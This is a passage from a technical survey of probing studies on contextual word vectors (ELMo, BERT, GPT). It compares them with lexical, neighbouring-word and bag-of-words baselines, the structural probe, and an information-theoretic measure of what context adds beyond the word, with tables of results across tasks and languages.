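On some other tasks, a larger probe does score higher. When Liu and colleagues used a probe with one hidden layer on ELMo, the score on named entities rose from 82.85 to 87.19. The score for predicting the label of the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's phrase structure rose from 67.50 to 78.80. They did not report GloVe scores for the larger probe, so it is unclear how much a word-level baseline would also improve.

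The gain from context also depends on how much text the model was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained ELMo's architecture as a language model on only the text of the Penn Treebank, a tiny corpus for language modelling. Averaged over their target tasks, its layer zero scored 66.53, and its two contextual layers scored slightly lower, at 65.91 and 65.82. The standard ELMo, trained on 800 million tokens, scored 64.40 at layer zero and 79.05 at the first contextual layer. The additional text changed layer zero little but raised the first contextual layer by 13 points. Liu and colleagues infer that a language model's early usefulness comes from lexical information. Their results also suggest that a model needs far more text to benefit from context.

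### What the probe learns from the spans

The lexical baseline uses one word for part-of-speech tagging, but more for the other tasks. For semantic roles, it receives the predicate and every word of the argument, which may be a long phrase. Tenney and colleagues' lexical baseline score of 74.1 for ELMo on semantic roles therefore comes from a probe that received a good part of the sentence, although each word was represented in isolation.

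The baseline lacks word order as well as the words outside the spans. Pooling sums the vectors in a span with weights that depend only on those vectors, so with ELMo's layer zero or GloVe, "the dog that chased the cat" and "the cat that chased the dog" produce the same pooled vector. The probe's input also doesn't include the order of the spans. For "Mary pushed John", it receives the pairs "pushed" and "Mary", and "pushed" and "John", with nothing to indicate that "Mary" comes before the verb. That order would be enough to identify the agent in an English active sentence. Some of the 19 points that context adds on core roles may therefore come from fairly simple information about position.

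A baseline taken from a transformer's input layer may include position information, depending on how researchers extract it. Liu and colleagues' results hint at how much this matters on a task where a probe receives two words from a sentence and decides whether one is the head of the other. In half of the examples, the researchers replaced the true head with a random word from the same sentence, so guessing would give 50%. GloVe reached 74.14% and ELMo's layer zero 78.27%, while GPT's layer zero reached 80.80% and BERT-base's 83.00%. Better word vectors are an unlikely explanation, because BERT's layer zero is worse than ELMo's at tagging parts of speech. GPT and BERT both add a position vector to their inputs, and a word's head is usually nearby, so position probably explains much of their advantage. BERT-base's best layer beats GloVe by 14.6 points on this task and its own layer zero by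 5.8.

The edge probe never has to decide whether two words or phrases are linked, because it receives only linked pairs, and the link itself narrows down the possible labels. *Asking without Telling* (2020) changed several of the edge-probing tasks to remove this hint by adding negative examples, which the probe had to tell apart from the genuine ones. These included pairs of words with no dependency between them, noun phrases that are not entities, and spans that are not constituents. For semantic roles, the negative examples were the closest pairs of predicates and phrases with no role between them. Where possible, there was one negative example for each genuine one.

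The entity results suggest how large the effect of gold spans can be. Tenney and colleagues' probe receives a span known to be an entity and only has to classify its type. ELMo's lexical baseline scores 92.0 on this task, and context adds 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues' probe receives one token at a time and has to determine both whether it belongs to an entity and which type. ELMo's layer zero scores only 64.39 on this task, and its best layer adds 18.5 points. The corpora and label sets differ, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but in these results the word alone nearly suffices only when the probe is given the entity spans.

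### Does context help syntax more than semantics?

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors improve on lexical baselines mostly on syntactic tasks, and comparatively little on semantic ones. ELMo's results clearly show this pattern, especially when measured by the share of errors removed instead of points gained. Context removes between 50% and 69% of the baseline's errors on parts of speech, constituents and dependencies, but 35% on coreference, 24% and 6% on the two proto-role datasets, and none on Winograd sentences.

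Relation classification is an exception, because it is meant to require semantic reasoning, yet ELMo gains 22.1 points on it, more than on any other task. Tenney and colleagues explain that the lexical baselines are poor, at 51 to 58, which leaves a lot of room to improve, and that many of the relations are easy to recognise from a key word elsewhere in the sentence. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the spans are "burst" and "pressure", so the baseline never receives "caused". When they gave the baseline an unordered list of the sentence's words, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain. A large gain on a semantic task therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has represented much about meaning.

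BERT-large gains 15.7 points over the baseline on OntoNotes coreference, slightly more than on dependencies, and removes 65% of the baseline's errors, compared with 58% for constituents. Tenney and colleagues submitted their paper before BERT's release and added its results later. In their summary, they still cite coreference as a semantic task where context helps less, which is true of ELMo but a poor description of BERT-large.

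The tasks also differ in how much training data they have. The semantic role probe is trained on 599,000 labelled examples and the part-of-speech probe on 2.1 million, while the proto-role probes have 7,600 and 4,900 and the Winograd probe has 1,800. A probe trained on so few examples may fail to extract information that the vectors contain. Relation classification shows a large gain with only 6,900 examples, so a large gain is possible with little data, but the semantic tasks with the smallest gains are also among those with the least data.

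Results on Liu and colleagues' broader suite of tasks give the claim mixed support. BERT-base's best layer makes 67% fewer errors than GloVe on semantic tags, almost the same reduction as on Penn Treebank parts of speech (68%). The reduction is 66% on the roles of prepositions, such as duration in "for 2 nights" and place in "at this hotel", but only 43% on the syntactic task of labelling the phrase three levels above a word. On coreference, ELMo's contextual layers do no better than GloVe (71.33% at best, against 72.96%), as Tenney and colleagues would predict. BERT-large fits their prediction less well, reaching 81.14%.

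These comparisons suggest that "syntactic" and "semantic" are too broad to predict how much context will help. A better predictor may be how much of the information that determines the label is already in the spans. The role of "for" depends on the phrase next to it, which a single-token probe on GloVe does not have. The proto-role of "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" depends partly on facts such as her being a person, which her name already indicates.

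The choice of annotation scheme also affects probing results, as Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) showed for semantic roles in *A Matter of Framing*. Tenney and colleagues used PropBank-style roles, which number a verb's arguments. VerbNet groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour and gives their arguments named roles such as "recipient", while FrameNet uses roles specific to a type of situation, such as "buyer" and "seller". PropBank is the closest of the three to syntax. Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed multilingual BERT on the same English text annotated with all three schemes. Their probe was simpler than the edge probe, with no pooling or hidden layers, and it learned separate layer weights for the predicate and the argument.

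On the argument, the layer weights resembled those of a dependency probe under all three schemes. On the predicate, the PropBank probe relied on the same layers as the dependency probe, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on layers that also served to identify the word itself. This makes sense because the available roles in VerbNet and FrameNet depend on the verb. A probe for a more semantic annotation therefore needs some lexical information, and its gain over the baseline will look smaller if the baseline already provides that information. The large gain on PropBank's core roles may reflect PropBank's annotation scheme as much as semantic roles in general.

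Kuznetsov and Gurevych also challenged the finding on proto-roles. They predicted a numerical rating for each of eleven properties and concluded that BERT's vectors do contain proto-role information. The mean squared error ranged from 0.47 for whether the argument is sentient to 1.29 for whether it exists as a physical object. They did not report the same probe's error on context-independent vectors. A probe could often guess sentience, the property predicted best, from a word such as "Mary" or "book" without any sentence around it.

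## Is the rest just the neighbouring words? Local-context baselines, 2018 to 2020

If a probe on contextual vectors beats the lexical baseline, the vectors contain some information about the sentence, but that information need not be grammatical. Suppose a model only copied each word's neighbours into its vector. A probe could learn that a word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective and that a word after "you" is often a verb. It would then tag "flour" correctly in both "sift the flour" and "you flour the pan" and beat the lexical baseline, even though the model had not analysed either sentence.

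Researchers examined this possibility in two ways. Some gave the baseline a little context, such as the adjacent words or the word order, and measured how much of the gain remained. Others trained probes to recover the neighbouring words from a contextual vector, to see whether a probe could use them as a shortcut.

### One or two words on each side

Tenney and colleagues added neighbouring words to their lexical baseline by replacing the first step of the edge probe, the projection of each token's vector, with a convolutional layer (CNN), which applies the same weights to a small window around every token. With one word on each side, and leaving out details of the network, it computes

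uᵢ = A₋₁eᵢ₋₁ + A₀eᵢ + A₁eᵢ₊₁ + b

where the vectors e still come from ELMo's layer zero and the probe learns the matrices A from the labelled data. If A₋₁ and A₁ are zero, this is the lexical baseline again. A wider version uses two words on each side. The measure of interest is the share of ELMo's gain that the window recovers:

share of the gap closed = (CNN − lexical) / (full − lexical)

Averaged over the tasks, one word on each side closed 72% of the gap, and two words on each side closed 79%. ELMo's average gain is 9.1 points, so the adjacent words account for roughly 6.5 points, the next pair for about 0.6, and the rest of ELMo's contribution for just under 2.

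The five-word window matched the full ELMo model on constituents, where ELMo gains 15.4 points over the lexical baseline. On dependencies, parts of speech and core semantic roles, Tenney and colleagues report that the window captured 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance. They presumably mean 80% to 90% of ELMo's gain over the lexical baseline, since that baseline alone already reaches 93% of ELMo's score on parts of speech. The window fell further behind on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles. They conclude that ELMo's small improvements on these more semantic tasks come largely from distant words.

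This conclusion is weakest for the proto-roles. ELMo gains only 1.0 point on the SPR2 dataset, about the size of the margin of error, so a share of that gain means little. Each proto-role dataset also has fewer than 8,000 training examples, and a CNN has to learn more from them than a probe on ELMo does. A lack of data is a less likely explanation for coreference and non-core roles, which have more than 170,000 examples each.

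Since the CNN matches ELMo on constituents, the task can hardly distinguish a model that represents phrases from one that stores nearby words. The match does not show that ELMo stores only a five-word window, because the CNN learned from 1.9 million labelled phrases and may have learned a good deal of grammar from them. The window restores some of the word order that the lexical baseline loses. In "Mary pushed John", the vector for "Mary" now reflects that "pushed" is on its right, which is nearly enough to identify her as the agent.

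### The whole sentence without its order

A bag of words is an unordered list of the words in the sentence, so unlike the CNN, it includes words at any distance but not their positions. This baseline recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain on relation classification, where a key word such as "caused" can be anywhere in the sentence.

Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment on the other tasks. The bag of words recovered 20% to 50% of the gain on entities, depending on the model, and much less of it on the rest. A list of the sentence's words does not show which noun is the subject, so it makes sense that it helps little with dependencies or semantic roles.

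### Dependency labels at a distance

If ELMo's vectors held only local context, the dependency probe should do badly when a word is far from its head. Tenney and colleagues tested this by scoring dependency labels separately for each distance. Full ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower for pairs separated by eight words than for adjacent pairs. Both CNN baselines did best on nearby pairs, and their scores dropped rapidly as the distance grew.

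The wider CNN covers two words on each side of a word and of its head. When eight words separate the two, the CNN doesn't receive the middle four, but ELMo's recurrent layers can carry information across them.

This is good evidence that ELMo contains information from beyond a word's immediate surroundings, but the extra information could be as simple as which of the two words comes first. Layer zero has no position information, so the CNN usually cannot detect the order once the two windows no longer overlap. In English, a noun well before its verb is far more likely to be the subject than the object, so a probe given only the order of the two words would do better than the CNN at long range. Tenney and colleagues did not test such a baseline.

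### Rebuilding the whole tree

In dependency labelling, the probe is given two words that are already linked, and a probe on ELMo's layer zero reaches 80.4. The words alone are much less useful for finding the links, a harder task that Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They also included baselines built from word position.

Their method relies on distance in the dependency tree, the number of links on the path between two words. Hewitt's introductory post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, illustrates it with "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree. "Chef" and "was" have five words between them but are directly linked, because the chef is out of food.

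The structural probe learns a single matrix B and measures the distance between two word vectors as

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B so that, for all pairs of words in each training sentence, this squared distance is as close as possible to the number of links between the two words. On a test sentence, the probe joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance (the minimum spanning tree). The score is the share of correct links, ignoring link direction and punctuation. A second probe estimates each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, and predicts that the shallowest word is the root.

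Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines with features that would help a parser but no ability to parse. They used four:

- Linear joins each word to the next one in a chain, so it uses word order and nothing else.
- ELMo0 is ELMo's layer zero, which contains the word and nothing else.
- Decay0 gives each word a weighted average of all the layer-zero vectors in the sentence, and the weight halves with each step away from the word.
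- Proj0 passes layer zero through a recurrent layer with random, untrained weights.

The table gives the results on the Penn Treebank.

| Vectors | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

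ELMo0, which represents each word without its context, finds 26.8% of the links, far fewer than a baseline that ignores the words and links each position to the next. Two occurrences of "the" have the same layer-zero vector, so the distance between them is always zero and the probe links them. Determiners almost never attach to each other. More generally, any two word types are the same distance apart in every sentence, whatever their relation.

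The word itself is much more useful for finding the root. ELMo0 finds it in 54.3% of sentences, probably because the root is usually a verb and some verbs are more likely than others to be the main verb. Decay0, which adds the neighbouring words, does no better.

The chain scores 48.9% because nearly half of the links in this corpus join adjacent words, so a model can score well from word order alone. ELMo's first contextual layer scores 50.2 points above the word-only baseline, 28.1 above the chain and 17.2 above Proj0. About a third of the apparent contribution of context therefore remains when ELMo is compared with Proj0, the strongest baseline. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from Proj0 were mostly chains with simple deviations, whereas the trees from ELMo and BERT matched the annotated ones over longer stretches.

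These scores also depend on the probe. A single matrix cannot combine a word with its neighbours as flexibly as a CNN can, so a different probe might still score well using nearby words, despite Decay0's low score. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a more traditional parser that has the same small set of parameters. On the same measure, the parser did better in seven of nine languages and by 11.1 points in English, although the trend reversed on a second, less common metric. Hewitt and Manning expected a neural network probe to parse better, but they chose the simple one to test the strict claim that one fixed transformation of the vectors reproduces the distances between all pairs of words.

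### Recovering the neighbours from a vector

The CNN and bag-of-words baselines show how well a probe could perform using nearby words. Separate experiments tested whether the contextual vectors encode those words.

Zhang and Bowman trained a classifier to take an LSTM's vector for one word and predict the word a fixed number of steps away. In "I love NLP", for instance, it might predict "I" from the vector for "NLP". The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in their corpus.

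They ran this test because of a puzzling result in their tagging experiments. With all the labels, a probe on the first layer of an untrained encoder reached 93.7% tagging accuracy, 3.8 points above the most-frequent-tag baseline. With 1% of the labels, it fell to 74.5%, 7.3 points below the baseline for that amount of data. They suspected that with enough data, the probe identifies the neighbouring words and memorises which tags go with which combinations of words.

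The untrained encoders were better at identifying neighbouring words than any trained encoder. If recovering the neighbours were all that mattered, they should also have been the best at tagging, but the language models beat them by about 3 points on tags and 8 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained models had learned real syntactic features. Their results are good evidence against the idea that probes use only the exact identity of the neighbours, but weaker evidence against the idea that a trained vector records, for example, that the previous word is a determiner without recording which one. That information is still local context, and it would be more useful for tagging than the exact word.

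Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, ran the test on BERT and ELMo, with 8,282 possible words and about 43,000 training examples. The table gives the accuracy of their probes, which had one hidden layer of 64 units. For BERT, each column uses the best-performing layer.

| Word to predict | ELMo, layer zero | ELMo, first contextual layer | BERT-base, best layer |
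|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85.0 | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

A probe on layer zero can sometimes identify a neighbouring word because certain words predict the ones beside them, as "New" predicts "York". Probes on the contextual layers are far more accurate. From BERT's third layer, the probe identifies the next word 62.3% of the time, out of more than 8,000 candidates. Accuracy falls quickly with distance, and three words away it is only about 9 points above layer zero.

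Kunz and Kuhlmann consider their figures conservative, since a probe that misses the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, such as another form of the same verb. Probes recover neighbours better from BERT's best layers than from ELMo's. BERT may therefore do better on syntactic probes because it stores nearby words more precisely rather than because it represents more grammar.

### What a vector reveals about other words

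Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested whether a word's vector encodes properties of nearby words as well as their identity. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained a probe on the vector of one word to predict a property of another. For example, one probe predicts from the vector for "questioned" whether the subject is singular or plural. For nouns they tested number, gender and animacy. For verbs they tested tense, whether the verb describes an action or a state, and whether it can also be used without an object (as "melted" can in "the ice melted").

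They designed the sentences so that a static embedding would be useless. To test for the subject's number, for example, they used only past-tense verbs, because "questions" reveals a singular subject and "questioned" does not. GloVe vectors scored at chance on every word except the one the question was about. The questions were yes-or-no, so on those other words any accuracy a contextual vector has above 50% comes from context.

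BERT and ELMo encoded the subject's number and animacy strongly in the vectors of all five words. BERT encoded gender much less strongly, and a probe recovered it about 75% of the time from words other than the subject. Probes on GPT's vectors were at chance for words before the subject, as expected for a left-to-right model, and close to perfect for most of the words after it. They recovered more about the subject than about the object from GPT's vector for the object noun.

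Klafka and Ettinger then trained a probe to choose the exact subject noun from 30 candidates. Its accuracy was far above chance but well below perfect, and they inferred that the models encode general features of a word more robustly than its identity. This would favour the view that models select useful information from neighbouring words rather than copying them. But choosing among 30 words is harder than answering a yes-or-no question, which partly explains the lower score. Encoding that a nearby noun is plural also falls short of representing the relation between that noun and the verb.

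### The context-only hypothesis and the replies to it

Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed a null hypothesis, the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task purely from the identity of the neighbouring words, which it recovers from the vector. They argued that researchers who claim to find linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the results of existing studies were not enough to do so.

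A layer-zero baseline cannot show whether a probe's accuracy comes from more than the neighbouring words, because layer zero contains no information about them, and a probe that only copied them would easily beat it. An untrained encoder such as Proj0 does contain that information, so it is a stronger baseline. But a trained model may store the same information in a form that is easier to use, so its 17.2-point lead over Proj0 could reflect better compression of the context. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that a decisive baseline is possible until researchers fully understand the representations.

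They also questioned the idea that a weak probe is safer. BERT's layer zero beat its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples on dependency labels, and with up to 512 on deciding whether two words are linked. If a contextual layer stored dependencies in a form that is easy to read, its advantage over layer zero should instead be largest when the probe has little data. Their informal analysis suggested that a probe on layer zero learns the easiest relations faster, such as the one between a determiner and its noun, because "the" is easier to recognise in that layer.

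When training data is limited, vector length alone can change the outcome of these comparisons. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of ELMo's layer-zero vectors by joining each one to a copy of itself, which adds no information. With small training sets, this made layer zero outperform the first contextual layer. With all the data (about 5,000 dependencies from 400 sentences), the doubling made little difference, as layer zero scored 72.7% without it and 72.9% with it, while the first contextual layer scored 85.7%.

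This is less at odds with Zhang and Bowman's results than it seems. With their smallest sample, also about 400 sentences, the language model's top layer beat its layer zero by 15.7 points on supertags. In both studies, contextual layers do better at that size. On dependency labels, layer zero leads only with smaller samples, of up to 1,024 examples for BERT and 2,048 for the doubled ELMo vectors, probably because a probe first learns a few very common words.

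The context-only hypothesis is also hard to reject in principle, because the words of a sentence and their order largely determine its grammar. A probe given enough neighbouring words and enough training could therefore learn almost any of these tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that vectors lie on a continuum, from those that leave the probe to learn the whole task to those that encode the answer directly. They recommend treating contextual vectors as collections of features that make a task easier or harder to learn, and plotting accuracy against the size of the probe and the training set instead of relying on one score.

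The best evidence against the hypothesis is how much accuracy probes keep at long distance. The word three places away can be identified from BERT's vectors only 14.7% of the time, so a probe cannot be reconstructing much of a long dependency from the exact neighbouring words. Yet a probe on ELMo loses only 7 points on dependency labels when eight words separate the pair. Klafka and Ettinger also tested longer sentences, such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The results were much the same, except that ELMo's vector for the object noun now contained markedly less information about the subject's number.

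Later work on the structural probe suggests that the distance between words still matters a good deal. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each dependency relation separately in five transformers, from BERT-base to GPT-J (6 billion parameters). In all five, the share of links the probe recovered fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Part of what the probes find is therefore concentrated among close neighbours, but they also recover some longer links.

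The probe did best on relations that use a small, fixed set of words, such as passive auxiliaries, and worst on relations between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". How common a relation was did not explain these differences. Vigneaux and colleagues found that the distance between the linked words and the diversity of the heads predict most of them. Relations with more varied heads were harder to recover, which suggests that these representations of syntax are still partly tied to particular words.

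They also ran their analysis on a version of RoBERTa, a BERT-like model, trained on sentences with the words in random order, and none of the patterns appeared. Knowing which words tend to occur together is therefore not enough to produce these results, and the model has to learn from text in its normal order.

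## Measuring in bits what context adds to the word, 2020

Accuracy records only whether a probe's top choice is right, so a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Most researchers would say that the better of two probes has more information, but accuracy doesn't measure information. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues defined probing as estimating the mutual information, in bits, between a label and a vector. They defined the contribution of context as the difference between two such values.

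### Uncertainty about a label

Let T be the label of a randomly chosen token and p(t) the share of tokens that have label t. The entropy of T is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the word:

H(T) = −Σ_t p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sixteen tags in Universal Dependencies for English have an entropy of 3.61 bits, rather than the 4 bits they would have if they were equally common, because some are much more common than others.

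The conditional entropy H(T | W) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the word type W. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty falls:

I(T; W) = H(T) − H(T | W)

In Manning and Schütze's counts from the Brown corpus, for example, "move", "president" and "progress" are nouns in 526 of their 663 combined occurrences and verbs in the rest, so the entropy of the tag, H(T), is 0.74 bits. Given the word, the remaining entropy is 0.75 bits for "move", 0.22 for "progress" and zero for "president". This averages 0.23 bits over all 663 tokens, so the word supplies 0.51 of the 0.74 bits (calculated from the counts). If the sentence always determines the tag, context supplies the other 0.23.

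### Control functions and gain

Let R be the contextual vector of a token. A control function c takes this vector and returns something simpler. Applying a function to a vector can discard information about the label but cannot add any, a standard result called the data-processing inequality:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Pimentel and colleagues used type-level control functions, which remove the context in two steps. The function id maps the contextual vector r to its word type, and a look-up function e maps the word type to a fixed vector, so c(r) = e(id(r)). For id to exist, it is enough that every contextual vector is unique. They considered this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but the vectors come from a continuous space, so two vectors have practically no chance of being identical.

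Researchers don't need to build id to run the experiment, because they have the text and can look up each word directly. The theory uses id to treat the static vector as a function of the contextual one. The lexical baseline is then the contextual vector with its context removed, so under the theory it never contains more information than the contextual vector.

The gain is the difference between the two:

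G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

H(T) appears in both terms and cancels. The gain also equals a conditional mutual information, the information that R adds for someone who already has c(R). To see why, note that c(R) depends only on R, so having both is no better than having R alone. The chain rule of information theory splits what the pair supplies into the part that comes from c(R) and the part that R adds to it:

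I(T; R) = I(T; c(R)) + I(T; R | c(R))

Subtracting I(T; c(R)) from both sides leaves the gain on the left and the conditional information on the right.

### Estimating the gain with two probes

The true probabilities behind these formulas are unknown, so a probe has to stand in for them. If q(t | r) is the probability that the probe gives to label t, its cross-entropy on N test tokens is

H_q(T | R) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ q(tᵢ | rᵢ)

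The cross-entropy loss on a token is 1 bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. On average, the cross-entropy equals the true conditional entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Apart from sampling noise, every probe therefore overestimates the remaining uncertainty about the label, and a better probe overestimates it by less.

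Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however large. This contradicts the common advice to keep probes simple so that they cannot learn the task by themselves.

To estimate the gain, they trained one probe on contextual vectors (q₁) and a separate one on static vectors (q₂):

estimated gain = H_q₂(T | c(R)) − H_q₁(T | R)

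true gain = estimated gain + KL₁ − KL₂

KL₁ and KL₂ are the errors of the two probes, and they cancel if they are equal. If the contextual probe fits worse than the static one, the estimate is too low and can even be negative, though the true gain cannot be.

### Results in eleven languages

The experiment used Universal Dependencies treebanks and the multilingual version of BERT, which splits words into pieces, so Pimentel and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's pieces. For dependency labels, they gave the probe the vectors of a word and its head. They used two main controls:

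- fastText vectors trained for the language in question.
- One-hot codes, which they implemented as a random vector for each word type that training could adjust.

Each probe was a neural network in which each hidden layer was half the size of the one before. For every estimate, the researchers trained 50 probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout (a technique that reduces overfitting), kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on the test set.

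The first table gives the results for part-of-speech tags, in bits. Its last column is the estimated gain of BERT over fastText as a percentage of H(T).

| Language | Training tokens | H(T) | One-hot | fastText | BERT | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 8.8% |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 4.4% |
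| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.8% |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1% |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.8% |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −2.0% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −2.0% |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −3.5% |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −4.2% |

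In English, the fastText vector reduces the uncertainty about a tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduces it to 0.23. The word alone removes 89% of the uncertainty, and the sentence removes about another 4%.

Dependency labels depend more on context.

| Language | H(T) | One-hot | fastText | BERT | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 12.2% |
| Korean | 4.17 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 8.7% |
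| Indonesian | 4.16 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 8.6% |
| Urdu | 3.83 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 8.0% |
| Marathi | 4.01 | 2.26 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 6.5% |
| Telugu | 3.64 | 1.85 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 6.2% |
| Czech | 4.24 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 4.1% |
| Basque | 4.03 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3.1% |
| Finnish | 4.42 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.2% |
| Tamil | 3.78 | 2.44 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.6% |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.2% |

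Here BERT beats fastText in every language, but in five of them the gap is less than 5% of the total uncertainty. For English, the uncertainty falls from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT. As in edge probing, the baseline benefits from receiving the head as well as the word.

### Why six of the gains are negative

BERT does worse than fastText on tags in six languages, although the difference in Telugu is practically zero. The data-processing inequality means the true gain cannot be negative, so the negative estimates must come from estimation error, with KL₁ larger than KL₂. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the error to the difficulty of learning the function id from a limited training set. The fastText probe receives a vector for the word directly, whereas the BERT probe must first separate the word from its context.

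Treebank size does not explain which languages are affected. Marathi has the smallest treebank and a positive gain, while Finnish has 54 times as many training tokens and a negative gain.

The negative gains show that some of the BERT probes fall short. In Turkish, the fastText probe leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so a perfect probe on BERT's vectors would leave at most that. The actual BERT probe leaves 0.36, so at least 0.13 bits come from the probe and not from missing information in the vectors. The English probe could also be falling short, to a lesser extent, but a positive gain would hide it.

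The argument that the word dominates is therefore stronger if it does not rely on BERT. Context can only remove the uncertainty that the word leaves, and the cross-entropy of the fastText probe is an upper limit on it. For English tags the limit is 0.39 bits, or 11% of the total uncertainty. It is 8% for Turkish, 6% for Finnish and 3% for Czech. Apart from sampling error, no contextual model could gain more than this on these treebanks.

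Pimentel and colleagues also computed H(T | W) directly from the treebank counts and got 0.26 bits for English. They warn that this method underestimates H(T | W) when many words are rare. The true figure for English should then be between 0.26 and 0.39 bits, from which we can calculate that the word determines roughly 89% to 93% of the tag information. The range for Finnish is 94% to 98%. The share is lower for Korean and Marathi, where the fastText probe leaves 20% and 28% of the uncertainty. The Marathi figure comes from only about 3,000 training tokens, so it probably reflects the lack of data more than the language.

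### What fastText gets from a word's spelling

The gains are small partly because fastText is a strong baseline. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016), Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues represented each word as the sum of vectors for the character sequences it contains, which also gives vectors for words that never occurred in the training text. According to *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017), these sequences usually have three to six characters, and the information could help with rare or misspelt words and with languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where words take many endings. Finnish and Turkish both have negative gains.

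A probe that has learned the tags of "slowly" and "quickly" can use the -ly ending to predict that "glumly" is also an adverb. A one-hot code for "glumly" doesn't help the probe unless the word occurred in training.

In theory, the two controls are equally informative, because both identify the word type and the fastText vector depends only on that type. In practice, the one-hot probe leaves 0.64 bits on English tags and the fastText probe leaves 0.39. In Finnish, they leave 0.80 and 0.19. The difference comes entirely from how well the probe generalises to rare and unseen words. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) supports this with probes trained on increasing amounts of data. Probes on random word vectors started well behind those on fastText, but slowly came close to them with enough English data.

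The measured gain from context depends heavily on the control. BERT's gain over the one-hot control ranges across languages from 7% to 31% of the total uncertainty on tags. For English, the gain is 0.41 bits over one-hot codes and 0.16 over fastText, so about three-fifths of the larger gain comes from information that fastText already provides.

The experiment does not separate the effect of spelling from that of similar use, because fastText also gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Zhang and Bowman's word vectors did not use spelling, and with 1% of the labels they still beat random vectors by about ten points on tags, so similarity of use probably explains part of fastText's advantage. Either way, the information comes from the word and not from the sentence around it, so fastText is the fairer of the two controls.

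### "At most 12% more information"

For dependencies, Pimentel and colleagues write that BERT reveals "at most 12% more information" than fastText. An earlier version of their paper, which covered six languages and only parts of speech, gave 5%. The 12% is for English and comes from dividing the gain of 0.55 bits by the total uncertainty of 4.48 bits. Other denominators give very different percentages for the same two probes. Only the first row of the table comes from the paper, and the others are calculated from its English figures.

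| BERT's improvement over fastText in English, as a share of | Tags | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| the total uncertainty | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| the information that the fastText probe extracts | 5% | 16% |
| the uncertainty that the fastText probe leaves | 41% | 55% |
| the fastText probe's errors (accuracy) | 50% | 59% |

Read literally, "more information than fastText" describes the second row, because BERT's probe extracts 4.03 bits and fastText's extracts 3.48. The last two rows are close to the relative error reductions in Tenney and colleagues' results, so bits and accuracy give roughly the same result for English when they use the same denominator.

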